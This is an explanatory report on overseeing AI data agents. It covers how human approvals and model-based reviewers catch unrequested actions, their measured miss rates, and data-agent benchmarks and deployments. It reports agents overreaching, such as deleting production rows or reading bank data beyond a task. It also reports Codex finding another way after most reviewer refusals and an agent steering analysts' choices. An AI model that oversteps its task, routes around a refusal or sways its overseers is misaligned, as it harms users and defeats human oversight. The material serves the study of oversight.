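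Approval rates also leave out approval requests that people have switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that when someone keeps approving the same kind of action, habit, fatigue or the need to keep working could explain it just as well as growing trust in the agent.

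### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to this use of their data, on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode.

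Users chose their own mode, so auto mode may not have caused the difference. People may prefer manual approval for risky work, in which case those sessions would contain more harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose that, per 10,000 sessions in each mode, the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Serious harm would then occur in about 6 manual and 7 auto mode sessions per 10,000, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. The result is encouraging for auto mode, but the controlled test is much better evidence.

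### Catch rates in other kinds of work

People did far better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. It took 18 actions, 7 of which, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond its assigned tasks. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions.

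Several differences from Anthropic's test could explain the gap. The requests were in plain language, and there were only 18, so people had little time to tire. Seven of the 18 actions were bad, which reminded people often to be suspicious, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session. The catch rate also depended heavily on the action. 21% of people approved a public post about the user's travels, but 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport.

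For a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions run and sent the other 10 to the participant for approval, including all 7 cases of overreach. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach and approved the rest, so fewer requests didn't make them noticeably more careful. The requests described each action neutrally, without explaining why the model had held it back. A data copilot's request could include that reason.

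A third group wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the day itself. They approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, so comparisons with the other groups are less reliable.

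The closest evidence to a data copilot's work concerns judgement calls, where no answer is simply wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, also from Anthropic, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial with 50 analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data. Each analysed a dataset with a coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

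The agent's preference had a smaller and statistically uncertain effect on the final recommendation, but the trial still suggests that an expert's approval may add little independent judgement. If the copilot's output makes a case for matching the retailer's customers by email address and name, the head of customer service may accept the rule and sincerely describe it as their own. The data engineer could reduce this risk by examining a sample of customer records before reading that case, though people may still change their minds after reading it.

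### How an automatic reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a series of checks. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. Edits inside the user's project also run immediately, because the user can review them in the version history. A language model checks all other actions in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is tuned to block uncertain cases. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through it before deciding.

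The model compares each action with a list of things to block and with what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. It doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls either, because those may contain hostile instructions.

The software returns a blocked action to the agent with a reason, as Databricks' auto-approve does. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it asks a person to decide. If nobody is available, it ends the run.

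Letting the agent try again prevents a mistaken block from stopping the job, but it can be the wrong response when a person has refused an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that a new attempt can feel like overreach if the person objected to the action's purpose and not just its method. If the retailer's manager refuses to let the copilot email customer names to a contractor, the copilot shouldn't upload the names to a folder the contractor can open.

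On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, compared with 8.5% for the quick stage alone. The two stages missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A similar reviewer could take "tidy up the customer table" as consent to delete inactive customers.

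OpenAI has a similar reviewer for actions that would take its coding agent, Codex, outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reviewer's effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer checked the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found another way in 4 of those 7 cases, so 3 actions reached a person instead of 720. In a separate test with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went too far. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was testing its own product.

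### When the request leaves out a limit

An independent test produced much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs, to Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The automatic reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. They blocked legitimate actions at about the same rate as illegitimate ones.

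These results are consistent with Anthropic's 89% because Anthropic tested clearly dangerous commands, while these tests used ordinary commands aimed at the wrong object. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without specifying whose, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a limit that didn't appear in the request or in the results of earlier tool calls, so a careful person new to the situation would also have had to guess.

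Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated its limits, such as the owner and project of the files the agent could delete. They had the reviewers judge the same actions again, with and without that sentence:

| Product | Unauthorised actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Legitimate actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
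| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents redid all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. The benefit will be smaller in practice, because Yang and colleagues took the limits from the test's answer key, and a busy manager will forget some. Still, it takes the retailer almost no effort to write a sentence such as "change only customers of the northern stores, and don't delete anyone with an open order".

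A stronger model can't make up for a missing limit. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models judged risk and intention better. But when Yang and colleagues gave Codex and Qwen Code stronger reviewers, the number of missed actions didn't fall. It fell with Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to give a second-stage verdict, which the product treats as a block.

The reviewer also has to know what an action refers to. Even when the limits were stated, reviewers who saw only the commands missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations, because a command such as "cancel job 4821" doesn't show who owns the job. When they could also read earlier query results, they missed 4%. Similarly, a statement that deletes customers by number doesn't show which store they belong to. Anthropic hides query results from its reviewer to protect it from hostile text, so a company has to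 weigh the risk of hostile text against the risk of missing harmful actions. For the retailer, it would be safer to have ordinary code look up each customer's store and give the reviewer only that information.

### Which approval requests to replace

The case for replacing most approval requests is that constant approval protects people much less than it appears to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes approval of every action as already under strain, and cites Microsoft's view that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to people. Frequent requests also push users towards no review at all. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether. Reducing requests also saves time. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude Code now works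 nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default.

An automatic reviewer still lets harmful actions through. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that asking people to approve everything doesn't work. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode missed, wants more independent tests, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Snowflake warns that the auto mode in its data agent "isn't a security boundary" and tells customers not to make it their only control in sensitive environments. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Claude Code now usually starts in auto mode, but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists manual approval as the better choice for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

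In data work, these reviewers can also miss a bad matching rule in a merge that the manager requested, because they mainly look for dangerous or unrequested actions. None of the catch rates above measures how well software finds that kind of mistake.

The case for replacement is convincing for the many small steps a copilot takes, especially on a branch where nothing affects live data, but much weaker for the retailer's merge and email. If software handles everything else, the head of customer service gets one or two requests a quarter, each with a full screen of evidence, and can spend ten minutes on them. Anthropic's 13.6% may be a poor estimate for a reviewer in that position. But neither Anthropic nor Yan tested one, so the retailer shouldn't assume that the catch rate is high.

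### Measuring a company's own reviewers

A company can measure how often reviewers catch harmful actions by adding a few fake requests with known faults to the normal stream and recording how people respond. The retailer could plant a merge that combines records for people with different dates of birth, an email whose recipients include an outsider, and a revenue table with some orders missing. The orchestrator marks these requests internally and never executes them, even if someone approves them.

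The results are useful only if the test resembles ordinary work. Planted errors should be rare, because people become more alert when every third request is faulty. They should appear at random times, so that the company can compare someone's first request of the day with their fiftieth. The screen must also show enough information to reveal the fault, because otherwise even a careful reviewer could miss it. It's fair to tell staff that such tests happen without saying when, and to reveal each one soon after the reviewer responds.

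People will sometimes disagree about what counts as a fault. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about which actions were safe, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people should therefore label each planted error independently, and the company should drop any error they disagree about.

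Suppose two of the retailer's reviewers each handle 400 good requests and 40 planted errors over a year:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Planted errors stopped ÷ planted errors shown | 12 of 40 (30%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| False rejection rate | Good requests rejected ÷ good requests shown | 12 of 400 (3%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Time per decision | Median time from opening the request to answering | 6 seconds | 45 seconds |

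The company needs all three measures, because a reviewer could score well on catch rate by refusing everything, or on speed by reading nothing. Yan's study likewise reports how many required actions people let through and how long they spent, which was about 8 seconds per request when they approved every action.

Reviewer B is slower than A and rejects more good work. Under the cost rule used earlier, with a 2% chance of error and a possible loss of $3,000 from a wrong email, B prevents $18 more in expected losses per request. B's extra false rejections cost about $1.40 per request and the extra time costs about $0.65 at $60 an hour, so B's approach is clearly better for emails. For the $400 rebuild, B prevents only $2.40 more per request, slightly above the combined extra cost of about $2.05.

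Forty planted errors give only a rough estimate of Reviewer A's catch rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. The retailer could pool results across reviewers to learn which kinds of errors people miss, and avoid ranking staff on small differences in catch rate.

The retailer should run the automatic reviewer on the same requests and build a table like the one from Anthropic's test. If people and software miss the same planted errors, a second approval won't help much, and the retailer needs a different kind of check, such as one that compares dates of birth. Planted errors cover only the faults that somebody thought of. When a real error turns up later, the retailer can look up the approval record, count the error as a miss if it was visible on the screen, and add a similar case to the next round of tests.

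## Checking results and finding where agents go wrong

The planted errors in such a test are all in requests that need approval. Most of a copilot's queries only read data and never reach an approver. Sending them all for approval wouldn't help much, because an approver mainly judges whether an action is safe, and these queries usually are. They can still return a wrong number without any error message, so the retailer has to check results as well as actions.

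### An order that counts twice

Suppose the retailer took two orders, worth $100 and $50. The first customer paid $60 by gift card and $40 by credit card, so the payments table has two rows for that order and one for the other. The manager asks for the total value of paid orders, and the copilot writes this query:

```
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN payments ON payments.order_id = orders.order_id
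```

The join creates one row for every matching pair of order and payment:

| Order | Order value | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $60 |
| 1 | $100 | $40 |
| 2 | $50 | $50 |

The query adds up the order values and returns $250 instead of $150. An approver would see a short, valid query on the right tables, with nothing dangerous in it.

The copilot should instead include each order once if it has at least one payment. Using `SUM(DISTINCT orders.amount)` can give too low a total because it adds equal order values only once. It returns $150 here, but if both orders were worth $100, it would return $100 instead of $200.

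The error is harder to see in a real report. If orders with two payments make up 2% of the retailer's $24.3 million in quarterly revenue, the report overstates revenue by about $486,000. That is within the plan's 5% limit, and the before-and-after test for the merge wouldn't catch it either.

### Five checks in order

The retailer should start with agreed business definitions, because the later checks depend on them. Hex's *Introducing DataBench* describes a mock office-supplies company where five columns could plausibly be revenue, and finance, marketing and operations each prefer a different one.

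Metric definitions are best at preventing query errors when software builds the query from them. In such a system, called a semantic layer, the agent only picks a metric and a way to group it, such as revenue by month, and fixed code writes the SQL. If the definitions record that one order can have several payments, that code can avoid counting the order twice. A written definition that the agent only reads doesn't prevent this error, because the agent can understand "revenue" correctly and still write a join that counts the order twice.

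In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud tested whether models answer more accurately by writing their own SQL or by using a semantic layer. They ran 11 insurance questions 20 times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was correct 90% of the time with its own SQL and 98.2% with the semantic layer. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the figures were 84.1% and 100%. The test is tiny, and Ganz and Perigaud both work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. They also had to add three tables to the data before the semantic layer could answer three of the 11 questions.

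Ganz and Perigaud's best argument for semantic layers is that when one can't answer a question, the user gets an error message instead of a plausible wrong number. Their claim that a semantic layer never silently returns wrong data is too strong, because an agent can still pick the wrong metric. In Hex's mock company, for example, the default revenue metric is correct but isn't what finance means by "booked" revenue.

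Software can also check row counts and unique keys after every step. In the payments example, two orders become three rows. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agents look for unexpected changes like this after every join. A row count also shows when a load has run more than once, since loading 100 rows three times leaves 300 rows in the table. In *ELT-Bench* (Jin, Zhu and Kang, 2025), one agent started the same load repeatedly in 12 of 100 tasks.

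Comparing row counts can miss errors in a join. Suppose the retailer has a third order, worth $70, that nobody has paid for. The join drops that order and repeats the $100 one, so the orders table and the result both have three rows. Checking for repeated order numbers reveals the problem. Neither check can detect a wrong value in the right row, such as an order amount that wrongly includes tax.

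The retailer can then reconcile the result with a total it trusts, usually from the accounts. This catches any error that moves the total by more than the allowed difference. The $486,000 error passes with a limit of 5% but not 0.5%. To use a limit that tight, the retailer first has to list the legitimate reasons for a difference, such as refunds that reach the accounts a few days later.

Reconciliation misses errors that leave the total unchanged, such as sales credited to the wrong store. It also can't check figures that have no counterpart elsewhere, like the number of duplicate customers. The trusted source also has to be reliable. In one of Hex's tasks, the agent has to list customers to chase for payment when two billing systems show different customers as overdue. The overdue flags are out of date, and a separate cash ledger shows that most of these customers have already paid. Of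 the models Hex tested, only Claude Opus 5 got this right.

For an independent query, a second person or model answers the same question without seeing the first query. This catches coding mistakes well, because two authors are unlikely to make the same mistake, but it works less well if both misread the question. In *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark*, Brown (2026) describes how ClickHouse, a database company, had three models from different developers answer 243 questions based on questions from its staff. On 39 questions, no two models agreed. All three agreed on about half of the 201 questions in the final test, and two of the three agreed on the rest. Brown acknowledges that models can agree on a wrong answer and that ClickHouse doesn't know how often this happened.

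In an invented example, two agents each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly, and an answer passes the check if both agents agree on it. They agree on 72 answers, of which 66 are right and 6 are wrong. One in twelve of the answers that pass is therefore wrong, which is much better than one in four for a single agent but still too many for published accounts.

Disagreement can also reveal a missing definition. Zanoli and colleagues asked three engineers to write queries for 30 columns whose official answers looked wrong. On average, two engineers got the same result only 57.8% of the time, and on 6 columns all three differed. These columns were unusually unclear, so engineers should agree more often on ordinary ones. But if two competent people keep getting different revenue figures, the retailer should define revenue before asking for another query.

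Expert review comes last because it costs the most. Experts can question assumptions that the other checks leave untested. In one of Hex's tasks, the agent has to determine whether orders that ship in several boxes generate more support tickets. At its highest effort setting, Claude Opus 5 counted everything correctly but concluded that each extra box causes complaints. The mock company's warehouse splits orders when stock is short or scattered, and those stock problems cause delays and complaints regardless of the number of boxes. Someone from the warehouse could have corrected the conclusion, whereas a second query would only have confirmed the numbers.

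Experts are less useful for finding a few bad rows among millions. They may also accept the copilot's framing, as the analysts in Anthropic's randomised trial often did.

Here is how the five checks would probably do against five errors in the retailer's reports:

| Error | Definitions | Row counts and keys | Trusted total | Independent query | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders with two payments count twice | Yes, if software builds the query | Yes | Yes, with a tight limit | Probably | Only if they read the SQL |
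| Revenue includes tax | Yes | No | Yes | Only if its author excludes tax | Probably |
| One store's sales appear under another | No | No | Only with a total for each store | Probably | If they know the stores |
| Mobile sales omit orders under the channel's old name | If the definition lists both names | No | Only with a total for mobile | Perhaps | If they remember the change |
| The report credits an advert for sales that would have happened anyway | No | No | No | No | Probably |

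### Loading data and building tables

The evidence on how often agents make such errors comes mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an answer key or a grading guide. ELT-Bench, by Jin and colleagues, tests agents on building whole pipelines. ELT stands for extract, load and transform. The agent loads the raw data into a warehouse and then transforms it into finished tables, called data models. The benchmark has 100 pipelines, with 835 source tables and 203 data models.

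Two pairs of early scores are in circulation, and both come from the same 2025 paper. The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, loaded the data correctly in 57% of pipelines and built 3.9% of the data models correctly. A different agent, SWE-Agent with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, managed 37% and 1%. Zanoli and colleagues took the lower pair as their starting point because they wanted to rerun the same agent software with a newer model. They then corrected the benchmark and scored the agent again:

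| Model and version of the test | Pipelines loaded correctly | Data models built correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original test | 37 of 100 | 2 of 203 (1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, original test | 96 of 100 | 46 of 203 (22.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, corrected test | 96 of 100 | 66 of 203 (32.5%) |

Zanoli and colleagues conclude that loading is largely solved for the sources and tools in the benchmark. That is fair, but a pipeline passes this stage if each table has the right number of rows, even if the values are damaged. The retailer should therefore also compare a few column totals with the source.

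The corrections followed an audit of the 81 tasks in which the agent had produced tables but failed. Claude Opus 4.5 looked for the cause of the mismatch in each of 660 columns, and an engineer reviewed all its findings. In 67 of the 81 tasks (82.7%), at least one mismatch was the benchmark's fault. For example, the agent gave a country's growth rate as 0.0441 and failed because the answer key had the same rate as a percentage, 4.41. Another column was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user", but the answer key marked those of two users who ranked about 306th by reputation.

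The 82.7% figure makes the benchmark look worse, and the agent better, than the other results do. Most of those tasks also contained an agent error, and the agent caused two-thirds of the mismatched columns. Correcting the benchmark raised the number of data models that passed from 46 to only 66, and two-thirds still failed.

The scoring is strict, since one wrong column fails a whole data model. On the corrected test, the agent got 84% of individual columns right, but that is little reassurance to a company that doesn't know which columns are wrong.

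Of the 442 columns the agent got wrong, 378 (86%) had faulty SQL logic or the wrong type of join. Only 16 failed because the agent lacked knowledge of the subject. Some joins dropped valid rows, and others created combinations that shouldn't exist. Another common mistake was asking for the single highest item when several were tied, which returns one of them arbitrarily. The agent also sometimes searched for "USA" in data that used "United States", which it could have avoided by looking at a few values before writing the query.

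### Newer tests

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, and newer models have done better on other benchmarks. Those benchmarks test different work, so their scores don't measure progress on ELT-Bench.

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents the Data Agent Benchmark, in which each question requires data from at least two databases. The researchers interviewed six companies about their data problems and recreated those problems in public datasets. For example, one table might identify a book as `bid_123` and another as `bref_123`, or a contract amount might appear as "1.5M" in one row and in words in the next.

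Stancil built ADE-bench with support from dbt Labs and describes it in *Building a better data agent benchmark*. The benchmark's tasks use projects in dbt, a popular tool for organising the SQL that transforms data. The agent might repair a broken table, add a new one or find the flaws in an analysis. According to dbt Labs' *ADE-bench*, a task passes only if all its tests pass. In April 2026, Paradime, which sells a data agent, published ADE-bench results for its own product and four others.

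In August, Snowflake released data-eng-bench, a benchmark it developed with Bespoke Labs. The agent works in a mock retailer's data warehouse with 579 source tables. It builds something new in 84 tasks and repairs a faulty table in 19.

| Test | Tasks | What counts as a pass | Latest results | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Agent Benchmark | 104 questions on 17 datasets | The response contains the right answer | GPT-5.5: 57% on one attempt | Some authors work for Hasura PromptQL, a data agent vendor |
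| ADE-bench | 43 in Paradime's run | All tests pass | Paradime's agent: 88%. Claude Code: 40% | dbt Labs sells dbt tools, and Paradime tested its own agent |
| data-eng-bench | 103 | All of 10 to 50 hidden tests pass | CoCo with Claude Opus 5: 74% | Snowflake sells CoCo |
| ClickHouse's test | 201 questions based on staff requests | Models judge it against an answer that at least two models agreed on | Claude Fable 5.1: 77% | ClickHouse sells a database |
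| DataBench | 100 analysis tasks | A model judges it against written guidance | Claude Fable 5: 85% | Hex sells analytics software |

These percentages don't show which kinds of work are harder, because the benchmarks have different pass rules. The Data Agent Benchmark accepts a response that contains the right answer even if it also contains wrong ones, while data-eng-bench fails a task for one missed edge case. Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Hex reports recent scores of around 85% on the Data Agent Benchmark, far above the 57% that Ma and colleagues measured. Part of the gap may come from an earlier, smaller version of the test, since EPIC Data Lab's *Data Agent Benchmark*, the public leaderboard page, listed only 54 questions in March. When Ma and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 54 of the cheaper questions, it scored 60%, compared with 52% on the full set.

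Product rankings also vary with the publisher. Paradime ranks its own agent first and Snowflake's third, at 65%, but Snowflake's test ranks Snowflake's agent first. HFS Research, an analyst firm, noted that no independent group had published a replication of Snowflake's own ADE-bench run. It added that Snowflake's agent reads the warehouse's access rules directly, while Claude Code and Codex have to connect from outside. Snowflake Labs' *data-eng-bench* accepts results from outside teams, but its maintainers review them first.

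Comparisons within one vendor's test can still be useful. In Snowflake's test, replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5 raised CoCo's score from 56.6% to 73.8%. With Opus 5, switching from Claude Code to CoCo added only about 4 points. For accuracy, a buyer therefore has more reason to care about which model an agent uses than about the vendor's claims for the software around it. The software does matter for cost, since Snowflake found CoCo about four times cheaper than Claude Code when both used Opus 5.

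Chubb reports in *Introducing ADE-bench* that when OpenAI's Codex scored 56% in an early run, Stancil cautioned that the number meant little except as a baseline for comparing agents. Stancil now recommends that companies replace the benchmark's tasks with their own and run them on copies of their data. The retailer would probably learn more from testing agents on twenty past requests with known answers than from any public score.

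An agent that completes a task once may fail it on the next attempt. The best agent on data-eng-bench passed 73.8% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 64.1% on all three attempts. On the Data Agent Benchmark, GPT-5.5 answered 70% of questions correctly at least once in five attempts, but the extra attempts help a company only if somebody can tell the correct answers from the wrong ones.

### What agents get wrong

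Current agents usually notice and fix SQL that fails to run. In ClickHouse's test, only four of 28 models gave any wrong answers because of such a failure. Most of the remaining mistakes produce no error message.

Studies differ on where these errors start. Ma and colleagues attribute 57% of wrong answers on the Data Agent Benchmark to faulty implementation, 31% to a wrong plan and 11% to the wrong data. In ClickHouse's test, among models with a substantial number of failures, a wrong plan accounted for 53% to 82% of each model's failures. The data may explain much of the difference. ClickHouse's warehouse is tidy, so the hard part is deciding what to calculate. Ma and colleagues deliberately damaged their data, so an agent with the right plan can still fail to read a date or an amount. In one case, an agent's search for "MALE" in medical records also matched every "FEMALE".

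The exact percentages are also uncertain. A language model classified the errors on the Data Agent Benchmark, and when a second model classified them, 44% were implementation errors and 42% were planning errors. In both classifications, agents usually chose the right tables. An approver who only confirms that a query uses the correct tables is therefore checking for one of the rarer mistakes.

*Evals for Data Agents* (Husain, 2026) summarises a talk by Shankar, who reported that agents often kept to their first plan after the data had contradicted it. If the retailer's copilot planned to match orders by customer number and then found that a third of the orders had none, it might continue and report a total for only the remaining orders. A rule that stops the job when too many rows fail to match would catch this.

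Stancil found that agents are good at faults they can see in the code, such as a syntax error, but worse at faults in the data, such as a bad value that breaks a join. When the request was vague, such as saying only that something was broken, agents often found the fault but also changed other things. The retailer should therefore review everything a repair changed, even if the original problem is gone.

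In Hex's tests, models did worse as tasks required more judgement. They scored 75% on direct questions and 66% on open-ended tasks, such as deciding whether to increase the advertising budget. On ten tasks with a tempting wrong answer, they scored 54%. A model graded the answers and gave the same verdict 96% of the time when Hex repeated the grading.

Many of these failures come from trying to answer a question that the data can't settle. In one task, similar to the retailer's merge, the agent has to decide whether to approve a batch of customer merges left over from a company acquisition. Claude Fable 5 noticed that nothing linked the old customer records to the new ones, yet it recommended merging a hundred of them when it should have answered that no merge was safe.

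More computing effort doesn't reliably fix this. In another task, a customer pays for a year and cancels four days later. At medium effort, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered that the customer keeps access until the year ends. At maximum effort, it did three times the work and confirmed that the company never cuts a paid period short, but still offered the cancellation date as a possible end of access. Only Fable 5's results consistently improved with effort.

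### Which work needs an expert

The evidence supports light, automatic checks where the correct result follows directly from the source or an agreed definition. An expert is needed when the agent has to decide what the data means.

| Work | Main evidence | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying data into the warehouse | 96 of 100 pipelines loaded | Row counts, unique keys and a few column totals |
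| Reporting a metric through a semantic layer | 98% to 100% correct in dbt Labs' small test | A comparison with a trusted total, and an occasional check that the agent chose the right metric |
| Fixing a clear fault in code | Stancil's observation that agents are good at this | Existing tests, and a quick review of everything that changed |
| Building new tables from several sources | 32.5% on the corrected ELT-Bench, 73.8% on data-eng-bench | Keys, reconciliation and a data engineer who reads the joins |
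| Answering a new question from messy data | 57% on the Data Agent Benchmark | An independent query, and someone who knows the data |
| Recommending a decision, or deciding who is the same customer | 66% on Hex's open-ended tasks, 54% on its traps | An expert who questions the assumptions before anyone acts |

A job can move up this table to lighter review if an engineer's first check still applies to later runs. When the copilot first writes the query for quarterly revenue, a data engineer should read it and reconcile the total with the accounts. If the retailer saves that query and runs it unchanged every quarter, automatic checks are enough until a source or definition changes. The full review is needed each time the copilot writes a new query. An expert still needs to review the rule for matching customers, because checking against a trusted total can't establish that two John Smiths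 are different people.

Nearly all these scores describe agents working alone, and in most of the tests nobody answers the agent's questions, corrects its plan or reviews its work before grading. A copilot with a good reviewer could do much better. Hex found that models were very good at fixing their mistakes once a person questioned the result, though it gives no figures. But the person first has to suspect a mistake, and none of these benchmarks measures how often a busy manager would question a result of $250 when the correct figure is $150.

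## What happened when companies delegated data work

Companies that run data agents could fill this gap, since their staff ask follow-up questions and reject answers that look wrong. But most published accounts come from the people who built the agent, and few compare the agent with the work it replaced. The best-documented failures come from coding agents that deleted a live database.

### Cleaning and querying 240,000 employee records

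In *RAG-Driven Data Quality Governance for Enterprise ERP Systems* (2025), Bin Vedat, Yarkan and colleagues describe a system they ran for a multinational construction company from January to June 2024. Staff had entered employee records in Turkish, Russian and English, so one city could appear under several spellings. Every three days, software copied new and changed records from the original database, translated them, corrected the spelling, combined different names for the same school or project, and wrote the result to a second database. Records that broke a rule, such as a city listed in the wrong country, went to a person, while the rest needed no approval.

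The retailer's merge changes the live customer table, but this system left the original records unchanged, so the company could rebuild the clean copy if a rule turned out to be wrong. In a manual check of 5,000 records, 97.8% of the corrections were right. If the rest were similar, about 5,300 of the 240,000 records contained a mistake, and nobody would notice one unless it also broke a rule.

Forty-seven employees could then ask questions about the clean copy, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the SQL. On 500 test questions, 92.5% of the queries ran and 90.7% of the results were correct. If the 90.7% is a share of all the questions, fewer than 2% of questions produced a query that ran but returned a wrong result, but it could also be a share of only the queries that ran, in which case about 9% of those queries returned a wrong result.

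The usage figures are hard to trust. The text gives 2,847 queries over the six months, but the results table has 347, and the average of 150 a day would come to about 27,000. At the stated $0.042 per query, the $4,847 bill for model calls would cover about 115,000 queries. GPT-4o can't have answered questions for the first four months, because OpenAI didn't release it until May 2024.

The main result is that the time to answer a question fell from 2.3 days to less than 5 seconds. The 2.3-day figure comes from older records of requests to the IT department and probably includes time in a queue. Nobody measured how long users spent checking answers or rephrasing questions, and no group of employees kept using the old process for comparison. The finding that the first version failed until the team cleaned the data is more believable, since developers have little reason to invent that.

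### A platform that has only passed tests

*A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation* (Manoj, Vijayakrishna and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer. Five agents work in sequence to write a query, analyse the result and produce a report with charts. The "production" data the paper mentions are real price records, and it reports 300 test cases but no deployment.

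The platform passed 286 of the tests (95.3%). It did almost perfectly on simple totals but passed only 21 of 25 conversations with follow-up questions. That is a concern for oversight, because a manager who asks "and without returns?" is asking a follow-up question.

Manoj and colleagues compared the full platform with a single agent using the same model. The single agent passed 218 tests and the platform passed 68 more, but 19 of those 68 were security tests, and the single agent lacked the platform's input filter. On the 260 analytical tests, the platform passed 246 and the single agent 197. That is still a large gain, but a company deciding whether to delegate the work would also want to know how well a human analyst does on the same questions.

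### OpenAI's in-house data agent

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a much larger deployment. OpenAI's agent answers employees' questions using a data platform that had 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 users in January 2026. By May, the platform had 90,000 datasets and about 4,000 users, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026). The user counts cover everyone on the platform, whether or not they use the agent. VentureBeat reports that thousands of employees use the agent every day.

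The person who asks the question also reviews the agent's work. The agent queries data with that person's permissions, lists its assumptions and links to the results of each query. The user can interrupt it. Emma Tang, who leads the team, told VentureBeat that the agent can write only to a temporary test area, which the team wipes periodically.

If the agent asks a clarifying question and gets no reply, it picks a default, such as the last 7 or 30 days. This lets the work continue, but growth can be positive over 7 days and negative over 30, so the user has to notice the assumption in the answer.

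The agent also offers to save corrections, either for one user or for everyone. A correction saved for everyone changes other people's answers, so one manager at the retailer could save "revenue includes pending orders" and alter finance's next report without changing any table. The retailer should send such corrections to whoever owns the definition before they take effect.

OpenAI's team estimates that the agent saves two to four hours per query, but hasn't published how it made the estimate. The team continuously tests the agent against handwritten queries but hasn't published an accuracy rate. Tang said the agent's main weakness is that it is often overconfident in its choice of table and starts the analysis too early. Instructing it to compare more tables before starting improved the results.

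The same team uses OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for riskier work. According to ByteByteGo, Codex wrote the code changes for moving 90,000 tables to another cloud provider in about two months, while purpose-built software controlled the order and kept the two copies consistent. Codex also investigates support problems and applies fixes, and an engineer reviews and approves around a hundred of these fixes a day. Even an engineer who did nothing else for eight hours would have less than five minutes for each fix. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after fifty requests, so it would be useful to know how many bad fixes are approved.

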